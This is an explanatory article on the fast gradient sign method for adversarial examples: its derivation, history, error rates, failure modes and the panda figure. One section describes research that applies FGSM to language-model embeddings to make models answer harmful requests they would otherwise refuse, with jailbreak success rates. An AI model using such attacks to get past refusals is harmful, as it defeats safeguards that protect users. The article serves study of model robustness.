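# The fast gradient sign method, the panda example and the limits of perturbation-based adversarial examples

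## Image classifiers, input gradients and the first adversarial examples

A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image with changes so slight that people still see the same thing in it, but which cause an image classifier (a program that assigns a label such as "panda" to a picture) to mislabel it. The best-known way of making one is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and its best-known illustration, a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels a gibbon after a faint change to the pixels. FGSM is named after the gradient, a quantity that engineers already compute whenever they train a network, and it replaced a much slower search published the year before.

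### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels. An ordinary file stores each pixel of a colour image as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Seoul National University's *First Approaches for Image Classification* gives the example of a cat photograph of 248 by 400 pixels, which comes to 297,600 numbers. The classifier has to turn all of them into a single label. One step on the scale from 0 to 255 is called a grey level. Researchers usually divide every value by 255, so that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a grey level is about 0.004.

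The simplest classifier is linear, with one weight for every combination of pixel value and class. To score the class "cat", it multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds the results. The 2025 lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n use ten classes and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier for this example needs 30,720 weights, usually plus one constant per class. A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and the last layer gives the class scores.

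A standard formula called softmax then converts the scores into confidences, which are positive and sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. Scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for ostrich become confidences of about 66%, 24% and 10%. The predicted label is the class with the highest confidence.

Most of the experiments on adversarial examples use one of three collections of labelled images:

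- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers), with 60,000 images for training.
- CIFAR-10: small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet: photographs, which classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

### The loss and its two gradients

Training starts from more or less random weights and improves them step by step. This requires a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. If the image above does show a cat, the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the confidence in "cat" fell to 10%, the loss would rise to 2.3.

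A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving the rate at which the loss changes when one number changes and all the others stay fixed. If the derivative for some weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass, starting at the loss and working backwards through the layers. It uses the chain rule to determine how the loss depends on each layer's weights and inputs. During training, the engineer uses the derivatives for the weights to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

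The same sweep also gives a derivative for every pixel value, called the input gradient, because the pixel values are the inputs of the first layer. Training doesn't use the input gradient because it changes the weights and not the image, but an attacker does. Lecture notes from MIT describe an attack as the reverse of training, in which the attacker holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to the image, within some size limit, that makes the loss as large as possible.

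### Measuring a small change

The perturbation is the array of changes added to the pixel values, and limiting its size requires a way to measure it. Two measures, or norms, matter most here. For example, in an image with only three pixel values, the perturbation (3, −4, 0) raises the first by 3 grey levels, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the third unchanged.

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For changes of size 3, 4 and 0, it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The max norm, also written L∞, is the size of the largest single change, which here is 4. If the perturbation is instead (4, −4, 4), the L2 norm grows to about 6.9, but the max norm is still 4. A max-norm limit therefore restricts how much each pixel value can change, but not how many can change. An attacker can change every pixel value by the full limit at once, as FGSM does.

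### What counts as an adversarial example

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give a formal definition with four ingredients besides the classifier f. There is a set T of clean images, in practice usually the test images of a dataset. There is a norm, and a small constant ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. And there is an oracle o, a function that returns the true label of an image and that stands for human judgment. An image x is a perturbation-based adversarial example if T contains a clean image x′ such that

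‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

From left to right, the conditions are that x lies within the budget of x′, the classifier labels the clean image correctly, people would give both images the same label, and the classifier gets x wrong. Removing the clean image and the budget leaves the broader class that Song and colleagues call unrestricted adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversarial example" more loosely, for any image that an attacker has modified to cause an error, even if the attempt fails.

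The oracle is the weak point in the definition because experimenters rarely show their altered images to people. They assume that a small enough ε leaves the true label unchanged, but whether it does depends on the images and the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, a paper on a rival attack, point out that overly large perturbations of MNIST images can change which digit the image shows, so a classifier that reported the new digit would be correct.

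Attacks differ in what the attacker knows and wants, which security researchers call the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can therefore compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Some black-box attackers can still submit images and observe the answers, while others can't. Few real attackers have a company's weights, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) says the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the one the attacker chose beforehand, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a school bus. The definition by Song and colleagues is untargeted.

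### How researchers found the effect

The idea of defeating a classifier with small changes is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces it to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues showed that year, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. They changed the words with the largest weights first. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so these attackers were in effect already following a gradient.

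Non-linear classifiers looked safer for a while. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study of malicious PDF files by Šrndić and Laskov, whose most aggressive evasion strategy fooled a non-linear classifier on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli thought the strategy suited linear classifiers but was too crude for non-linear ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) used the gradient instead. Its attacker changes only the input to an already trained classifier, step by step, in the direction that most lowers the "malicious" score, up to a fixed total change.

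They demonstrated the method on MNIST, with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, and the changes could add up to at most 5,000, an average of about 6 per pixel. The classifier soon labelled a 3 as a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. With PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Small neural networks resisted the plain version of the attack better, because the gradient is almost zero where a network's output is very close to 0 or 1, so it can't guide the attacker's changes. The same problem can affect any method that relies on gradients. Adding a second term to the search, which pulled the file towards known harmless ones, allowed the attack to make progress again.

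Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon independently and by accident, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to find out which image features a deep network relied on, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected to see a different background or a reshaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

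Their search is a targeted white-box attack. For a clean image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

In words: find the closest valid image that the classifier labels l. An exact solution is hard to compute, because the condition on the label gives an optimizer no slope to follow. They therefore replaced that condition with the loss for the wrong label, and minimized

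c|r| + loss(x + r, l), again with x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The constant c sets how heavily the minimization penalizes changes to the image. If c is very high, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while if c is very low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore runs the whole minimization for a series of values of c to find a small perturbation that still produces the label l. Each run uses L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm that takes many gradient steps and uses the earlier ones to estimate how the loss curves. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

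Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier that had started the boom in deep learning in 2012, and published a randomly picked set of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". They report an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. Distortion means the root-mean-square change in pixel values, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, this is less than two grey levels.

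In the MNIST experiments, the direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Because the search for a perturbation continues until the label changes, the informative number is the distortion needed rather than the final accuracy. Two small neural networks needed average adversarial distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 to reach zero accuracy, but neither made a single error on the same images with random noise of 0.1.

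Linear classifiers had the same weakness, at distortions between 0.062 and 0.14. The most robust of them performed poorly even on unaltered test digits, misclassifying 20%. Many of the images that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool one network also fooled others.

### The cost of the search

Szegedy and colleagues also used the L-BFGS attack to make a classifier more accurate. They mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, continually replaced them with new ones, and brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size that they trained with a standard penalty on large weights. This was an early form of adversarial training, in which an engineer trains a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights. The engineer has to keep making new examples because the old ones become outdated as the weights change.

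L-BFGS is too slow to attack a whole training set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a 2015 laptop. One example took more than 2 seconds on one MNIST network and more than 4 on the other, and more than 7 seconds on one CIFAR-10 network and more than 50 on the other. They give no L-BFGS time for ImageNet networks. At 50 seconds each, generating one adversarial example for every CIFAR-10 training image would take about 29 days. FGSM took at most 180 milliseconds per example on the same four networks, so the whole set would take at most two and a half hours.

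Goodfellow and colleagues say that adversarial training was not yet practical because of this "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop." They wanted a perturbation they could compute with one gradient and no search, even if it was larger than the minimum.

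## How the fast gradient sign method computes a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method takes a clean image, its true label and a budget ε, and produces an altered image after one pass forward through the classifier and one pass back. The attacker has nothing to tune except ε. Goodfellow and colleagues write the perturbation η as a single formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ stands for the classifier's weights, x is the clean image, y is its true label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to x.

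### The recipe

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the clean image forward through the classifier to get the class scores.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the true label.
3. Run backpropagation from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient.
4. Replace each derivative by its sign: +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is exactly zero.
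5. Multiply the signs by ε.
6. Add the result to the clean image.
7. Clip the sum to the valid range, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

In pseudocode:

```
function FGSM(model, x, y, epsilon):
    scores = model(x)                        # forward pass
    loss   = cross_entropy(scores, y)        # loss for the true label
    g      = gradient(loss, x)               # backward pass to the pixels
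    x_adv  = x + epsilon * sign(g)           # equal step for every pixel value
    return clip(x_adv, 0, 1)                 # valid pixel range
```

Suppose ε is 0.1. A pixel value of 0.50 with a derivative of 0.003 becomes 0.60. A pixel value of 0.95 with a derivative of 2 would become 1.05, but clipping reduces it to 1.

Unlike the L-BFGS search, FGSM doesn't check whether the label has changed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore sometimes call the output a "candidate adversarial image", and researchers usually measure FGSM's strength by the share of candidates that the classifier gets wrong.

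### Why the formula uses the sign

The attacker would ideally find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most:

maximize J(x + η) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is a hard problem for a neural network, because the loss is a complicated function of the pixels. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the clean image. If g₁, …, gₙ are the entries of the input gradient, then for small changes

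J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The first term, J(x), is the loss on the clean image, which the attacker can't affect. Only the sum matters. A max-norm budget allows each ηᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximize each term of the sum separately. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, call this property separability. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, which means ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). It then contributes ε|gᵢ|. Adding up all the terms gives a total increase of

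ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. No other perturbation within the budget raises the linearized loss by more. The same fact is useful in training: *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) proves that the sign of the gradient is the steepest direction under the max norm, in order to explain training algorithms that update weights by sign.

An L2 budget leads to a different answer, because a larger change to one pixel value leaves less room for the others. The best perturbation then points exactly along the gradient:

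η = ε · g / ‖g‖₂,

which raises the linearized loss by ε‖g‖₂. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derive both cases from one formula that covers a whole family of norms. It also covers an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. In that case the attacker should spend everything on the pixel value with the largest derivative.

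For a tiny image with three pixel values, an input gradient of (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.1, the three solutions are:

| Norm that limits the perturbation | Best perturbation | Increase in the linearized loss |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm (FGSM) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.062 |
| L2 | (0.098, −0.020, 0.004) | 0.051 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.050 |

The max norm gives the largest increase because it is the loosest limit. Any perturbation that satisfies the L1 or L2 limit also satisfies the max-norm limit with the same ε, but the reverse is not true. Values of ε are therefore comparable only within one norm.

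### What taking the sign discards

The sign keeps the direction in which each pixel value should move but discards the size of the move's effect. In the three-pixel example, FGSM changes the last value as much as the first, although the last contributes only 0.002 of the 0.062 increase. A practical advantage is that an attacker doesn't need to know whether a model's gradients are typically large or small, since the perturbation has the same size either way.

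Taking the sign also has a drawback, because the perturbation usually no longer points in the direction of the gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measure the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. For n non-zero derivatives, the cosine of this angle is ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂). With two pixel values and derivatives of 0.5 and 0.1, the gradient points mostly along the first pixel, while the sign vector gives both pixels equal weight, and the angle between them is 33.7 degrees. The angle is zero only if all the derivatives have the same magnitude. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sign-based attacks are biased and inefficient.

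For plain FGSM this conclusion seems too strong. Angles matter when perturbations are measured by straight-line distance, but the derivation above shows that under a max-norm budget the sign vector is the best choice as long as the linear approximation holds. The criticism is stronger for attacks that take many small steps, because a small step doesn't use up the budget and could move some pixel values further than others. Cheng and colleagues tested such attacks on ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16 grey levels, replacing the sign with the gradient itself, rescaled to the same length. Both versions succeeded almost every time on the network used to compute the perturbations, but their success rates differed on other networks. In one pairing of source and target networks, using the rescaled gradient raised the success rate from 29.4% to 41.9%, and to 48.7% with a tuned scale.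 *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, lists further methods that scale the gradient directly or drop the sign operation.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested how many of the signs an attacker needs by running FGSM with partly wrong signs on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Correct signs for the 30% of pixel values with the largest derivatives were enough to make each network misclassify about 70% of the images. This helps a black-box attacker, who may be able to estimate the signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack starts with a guess at the signs, flips them for large blocks of pixels and then for smaller ones, and keeps each flip that raises the loss. It needed an average of 12 queries per image against a standard MNIST model.

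### Aiming for a chosen label

FGSM as described is untargeted. A targeted version needs two changes to the formula. The attacker computes the loss for the label they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target)).

Lowering the loss for the target label raises the classifier's confidence in that label. Kurakin and colleagues tried targeting a random class and the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the clean image. In both cases, the gradient doesn't use the true label. An untargeted attacker who doesn't know the true label can use the network's prediction instead, which gives the same perturbation whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly.

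### A worked example

A logistic classifier with two classes computes one score, s = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Its confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose it takes MNIST-sized images of 784 pixels, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a clean image of the first class has a score of 3. The confidence is then about 95%.

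The loss is −ln p, where p is this confidence, and its derivative with respect to pixel i is −(1 − p)wᵢ. With 1 − p at 0.047, every derivative has a magnitude of about 0.0024. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so these small magnitudes don't affect the size of the perturbation. It lowers each pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises each pixel with a negative weight by ε.

If ε = 0.1 and no pixel is close enough to 0 or 1 for clipping to matter, the change to each pixel lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Over 784 pixels this comes to 0.1 × 39.2 = 3.92, where 39.2 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The score drops from 3 to −0.92 and the confidence in the correct class from 95% to about 28%, so the classifier chooses the other class. The smallest ε that brings the score to zero is 3/39.2, or about 0.077, which is roughly 20 grey levels.

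Clipping can substantially reduce the perturbation's effect. Real MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, and a pixel already at 0 can't go lower. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1 and half of the changes pointed outside the valid range, the score would fall by only 1.96, to 1.04, and the classifier would still be right, with a confidence of about 74%.

FGSM is exact for this model, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. The score is exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values, so FGSM finds the perturbation that lowers it most, at any ε. That perturbation also raises the loss most, because the loss always rises when the score falls. The linearized loss, however, greatly underestimates the size of the effect. It predicts a rise of 0.19, but the loss actually rises by 1.21, from 0.05 to 1.26.

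This no longer holds once there are more than two classes. The input gradient then mixes the weights of all the classes in proportions that depend on the classifier's confidences, which change with the image. In a deep network the effective weights change too, because hidden units switch on and off. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image for the whole step, as if it were constant. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after an FGSM step falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε². Halving ε thus cuts the shortfall to about a quarter, if ε is small and the loss is smooth. The proof doesn't establish how large the shortfall is at the budgets attackers use.

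### The error rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to be good enough, since engineers design neural networks to behave in fairly linear ways so that they are easy to train. They tested FGSM on several models:

| Data | Model | ε | Error rate on FGSM images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
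| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Twelve maxout networks combined | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network, whose units each compute several weighted sums and pass on the largest, misclassified only about 1% of the clean test digits. Under attack, it made fewer errors than the linear softmax model but was much more confident in its wrong answers. Combining twelve networks didn't help when the attacker computed the gradient for the whole group.

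Logistic regression on 3s and 7s is a real instance of the worked example. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the altered ones. Unlike the other models in the table, the RBF network had almost no confidence in its mistakes, though it still made many. Its units respond only to images close to a stored pattern, so its confidence drops sharply once an image moves away from that pattern.

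These perturbations are large. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which people can easily see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel in a digit essentially means "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different scale, because preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. An ε of 0.1 there is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white. For ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method with the panda but gave no error rate.

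### When one step fails

Kurakin and colleagues reported the missing ImageNet figure two years later. The Inception v3 network misclassified 63% to 69% of images perturbed with FGSM, for budgets between 2 and 32 grey levels. The attack did not cause all of these errors, since the network also misclassified about 22% of clean images. The error rate varied by only six percentage points, even though the largest budget was sixteen times the smallest.

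Because the loss can curve, a full FGSM step can lower it instead of raising it. Suppose that changing one pixel value by η changes the loss by 2η − 25η². The derivative at the start is 2, so FGSM increases the pixel value. The loss rises until η = 0.04, where it is 0.04 higher than at the start, and then falls. At η = 0.1 it is 0.05 lower than at the start, so an attacker who takes the full step with ε = 0.1 improves the classifier's answer.

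The targeted version, aimed at the least likely class, shows the same overshoot on ImageNet. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at ε = 2 grey levels and 27.2% at ε = 8, but rose to 29.5% at ε = 16. A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, because every perturbation that fits within 8 grey levels also fits within 16, but one long step couldn't make use of the extra budget. Repeating the same targeted step in small increments, with a fresh gradient each time, fooled the network more than 99% of the time. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes the limitation to FGSM always moving by the fixed amount ε, which leaves other points within the budget insufficiently explored.

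FGSM can also fail because the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this happens with the cross-entropy loss. Each term in the input gradient is multiplied by either 1 − p, where p is the confidence in the true label, or the confidence in one of the other labels. When p is very close to 1, all of these factors are close to zero. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers round tiny numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged.

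FGSM can fail even when a classifier is not robust, as the logistic classifier from the worked example shows. If an engineer multiplies its weights and its constant by 10, it classifies every image as before and is just as easy to fool. But the score of the clean image is now 30, and 1 − p is about 10⁻¹³. A program that uses ordinary 32-bit numbers stores p as exactly 1 and computes 1 − p as 0. FGSM then returns the clean image unchanged, and the attacker might conclude that the classifier is secure.

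Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model designed to resist attacks. They used projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps and depends on the same gradient. At first the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the attack achieved very little. They then divided the model's class scores by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change its decisions, and the attack became much more effective.

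Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, turn this repair into a general rule. Before computing the loss, they divide the scores by the gap between the two highest and multiply them by a factor chosen to minimize the worst-case rounding error. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes, attacks using this loss were stronger than attacks using the plain cross-entropy loss. However, rescaling only reduces rounding error and can't correct a step that overshoots.

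### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

Computing even one gradient per example can take a lot of computation if the model is large and the attacker wants thousands of adversarial examples. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass and estimate the gradient from numbers that the forward pass already produces. They tested this on three language models, not on image classifiers. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack changes these numbers instead of pixel values. It succeeds if the altered embeddings lead the model to answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

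Ciosek and colleagues first run a set of training prompts through the model, compute the true gradients, and record them with the hidden states, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the direction of the gradient from the hidden state at one intermediate layer. To attack a new prompt, they run the model only as far as that layer, apply the regression, take the sign of the result and multiply it by ε. This skips the later layers of the forward pass and the entire backward pass.

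On the model Qwen3-4B, perturbations per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5, but the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. Successful attacks per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11. The success rate fell from 24.5% to 11.6% on Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 18.6% to 15.4% on Llama-2-7B.

Results were worse on JailbreakBench, a second collection of requests. With predicted gradients, FGSM's success rate fell from 22% to 4% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 6% to zero on the other two models. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts. The comparison may also somewhat favour predicted gradients, because Ciosek and colleagues chose the perturbation budget that gave them the most successes per second.

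The predictions are rough. In a separate experiment with the L2 version of the attack on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted and true gradients agreed on 59% to 65% of the signs, compared with 50% for guessing. Surprisingly, the predicted gradients succeeded more often than the exact ones in that experiment, at 22% against 8% on JailbreakBench. This probably reflects the weakness of a single L2 step on these models more than the quality of the predictions.

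Fitting the regression for the L2 experiment took between 159 and 260 seconds, which the attacker makes up after about 1,300 to 2,100 prompts. The method therefore suits someone who needs many adversarial examples against one fixed model and doesn't mind missing some. It is a poor way to find out whether a particular input is vulnerable, since the exact gradient usually succeeds more often. It also seems poorly suited to adversarial training, because the weights change at every step and the regression may need refitting.

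## What the panda example shows and whether it survives as an image file

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated FGSM with a row of three pictures: a photograph of a panda, a square of coloured noise, and what looks like the same photograph. The network is GoogLeNet, a 2014 Google classifier that sorts photographs into the ImageNet classes. The figure is easy to misread, and it's unclear whether GoogLeNet would still misclassify the altered photograph after it was saved as an ordinary image file.

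### The three panels

| Panel | GoogLeNet's label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | panda | 57.7% |
| Sign pattern alone | nematode | 8.2% |
| Photograph plus 0.007 times the sign pattern | gibbon | 99.3% |

GoogLeNet labels the clean photograph correctly, but without much confidence. The cross-entropy loss for "panda" is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55.

The middle panel shows the signs of the input gradient at full strength. Almost every value is +1 or −1, which is why it looks like dense coloured static. FGSM multiplies this pattern by 0.007 before adding it to the photograph, so the displayed noise is about 143 times as strong as the perturbation. GoogLeNet classifies the noise by itself as "nematode", a kind of roundworm, with 8.2% confidence. This is well above the 0.1% that each class would get from an even split over 1,000 classes, but it is still a weak guess, and the attack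 doesn't use it. The pattern also doesn't contain a faint picture of a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that people can't recognize any meaningful structure in it even at a visible strength.

In the third panel, GoogLeNet is far more confident in the wrong label than it was in the right one. Its confidence in "panda" is at most 0.7%, so the loss is at least 4.96, which is at least nine times its value on the clean image.

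The formula in the figure is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the image away from "panda" without aiming at "gibbon" or any other class. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post that Goodfellow co-wrote, instead describes the perturbation as calculated to make the network classify the image as a gibbon. The blog post is probably loosely worded, since the formula has no term for a target label.

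### One photograph and one network

The panda example is an existence proof that a single gradient step can turn a correct answer on a real photograph into a very confident error. GoogLeNet's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether its label is right.

One example can't show how often this happens. Goodfellow and colleagues don't say how they picked the panda or how many other photographs they tried, so 99.3% may be an unusually high confidence. The figure also doesn't show whether a smaller ε would have been enough or whether the same altered image fools other networks. Elsayed and colleagues write that the attack has "moderate but limited ability" to fool other networks, but they give no numbers for the panda.

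A documented re-run of the panda example on a newer network is hard to find. The closest equivalent uses another animal and an older network. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) applied FGSM to OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier from 2013. OverFeat correctly classified a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with 99% confidence. After a perturbation of 1/255 per pixel value, it classified the image as "rock crab" with 93% confidence, and its confidence in "agama" fell to 0.006%.

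Dziugaite and colleagues also ran the same attack on every image in the ImageNet validation set. OverFeat's average confidence in its original top label dropped from about 60% to below 15%. This result and the high error rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured on Inception v3 make it unlikely that the panda was an unusual case.

### How large is 0.007?

The meaning of ε = 0.007 depends on how a program converts the whole-number pixel values in an image file to real numbers before the network receives them. There is no standard conversion, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists several that engineers use for ImageNet networks. Some produce inputs that span one unit, such as 0 to 1, where one grey level is 1/255, and others produce inputs from −1 to 1, where it is 2/255.

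When a program writes the altered image back to a file, it has to turn fractional values into whole numbers. It can round to the nearest one or truncate, which means dropping the fraction. The table shows what would happen to a pixel value of 100 that FGSM lowers or raises by 0.007:

| Input range | One grey level | 0.007 in grey levels | Lowered / raised value | After rounding | After truncation |
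|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | about 1.8 | 98.2 / 101.8 | 98 / 102 | 98 / 101 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | about 0.9 | 99.1 / 100.9 | 99 / 101 | 99 / 100 |

Rounding would preserve the perturbation in both cases and make it slightly larger. Truncation would distort it. With inputs from −1 to 1, truncation would remove every increase and enlarge every decrease to a full grey level, so the saved image would keep about half of the pattern and be very slightly darker.

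The caption of the panda figure equates an ε of 0.007 with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image "after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers". This best fits pixel values ranging from −1 to 1, where the smallest bit is worth 0.0078. Goodfellow and colleagues may have truncated 0.0078 to 0.007, in which case the true ε was exactly one grey level. If they used exactly 0.007, it was about 0.9 grey levels. Bu and colleagues take the caption to mean a whole grey level and conclude that FGSM loses almost nothing when someone saves the image.

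In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the data science site KDnuggets, Goodfellow explains that the panda perturbation was added to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. Elsayed and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, likewise write that a standard PNG file can't store the perturbation, because it is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range.

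Rounding doesn't erase a change of 0.9 grey levels, even though it is smaller than 1/255 of the range. Rounding erases a change only if it is below half a grey level, which for inputs from −1 to 1 means an ε below about 0.0039. For 0.007 to be that small, the inputs would have to span more than about 3.6 units. They could if engineers also divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, but then 0.007 would not match the smallest bit, which would contradict the caption.

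The statements are therefore inconsistent, and to resolve this we would need to know the exact conversion, the unrounded ε and the program that saved the figure. If Goodfellow's account is right, the first and third pictures in the published figure are identical, and GoogLeNet would label both "panda" if given the images from the paper.

If the change to the panda image was too small to store in a file, that would have been deliberate. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a camera or file format discards differences below its precision anyway, so a sensible classifier shouldn't change its answer because of them. The panda is therefore a striking demonstration of how GoogLeNet behaves as a mathematical function. But someone who wants to fool a website's classifier has to upload a file, and the file would lose a change that small.

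### Adversarial examples that are not images

Many later papers have the same gap between numbers in memory and an image file. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from major computer vision conferences in 2019. In 88% of them, the attacks produced arrays of real numbers that were not valid digital images. Two of the three exceptions were physical attacks using printed patches or patterns on a screen, and the third could round its result after every step. The pictures printed in the other papers had been rounded for publication, so readers can't be sure they would still fool the classifier.

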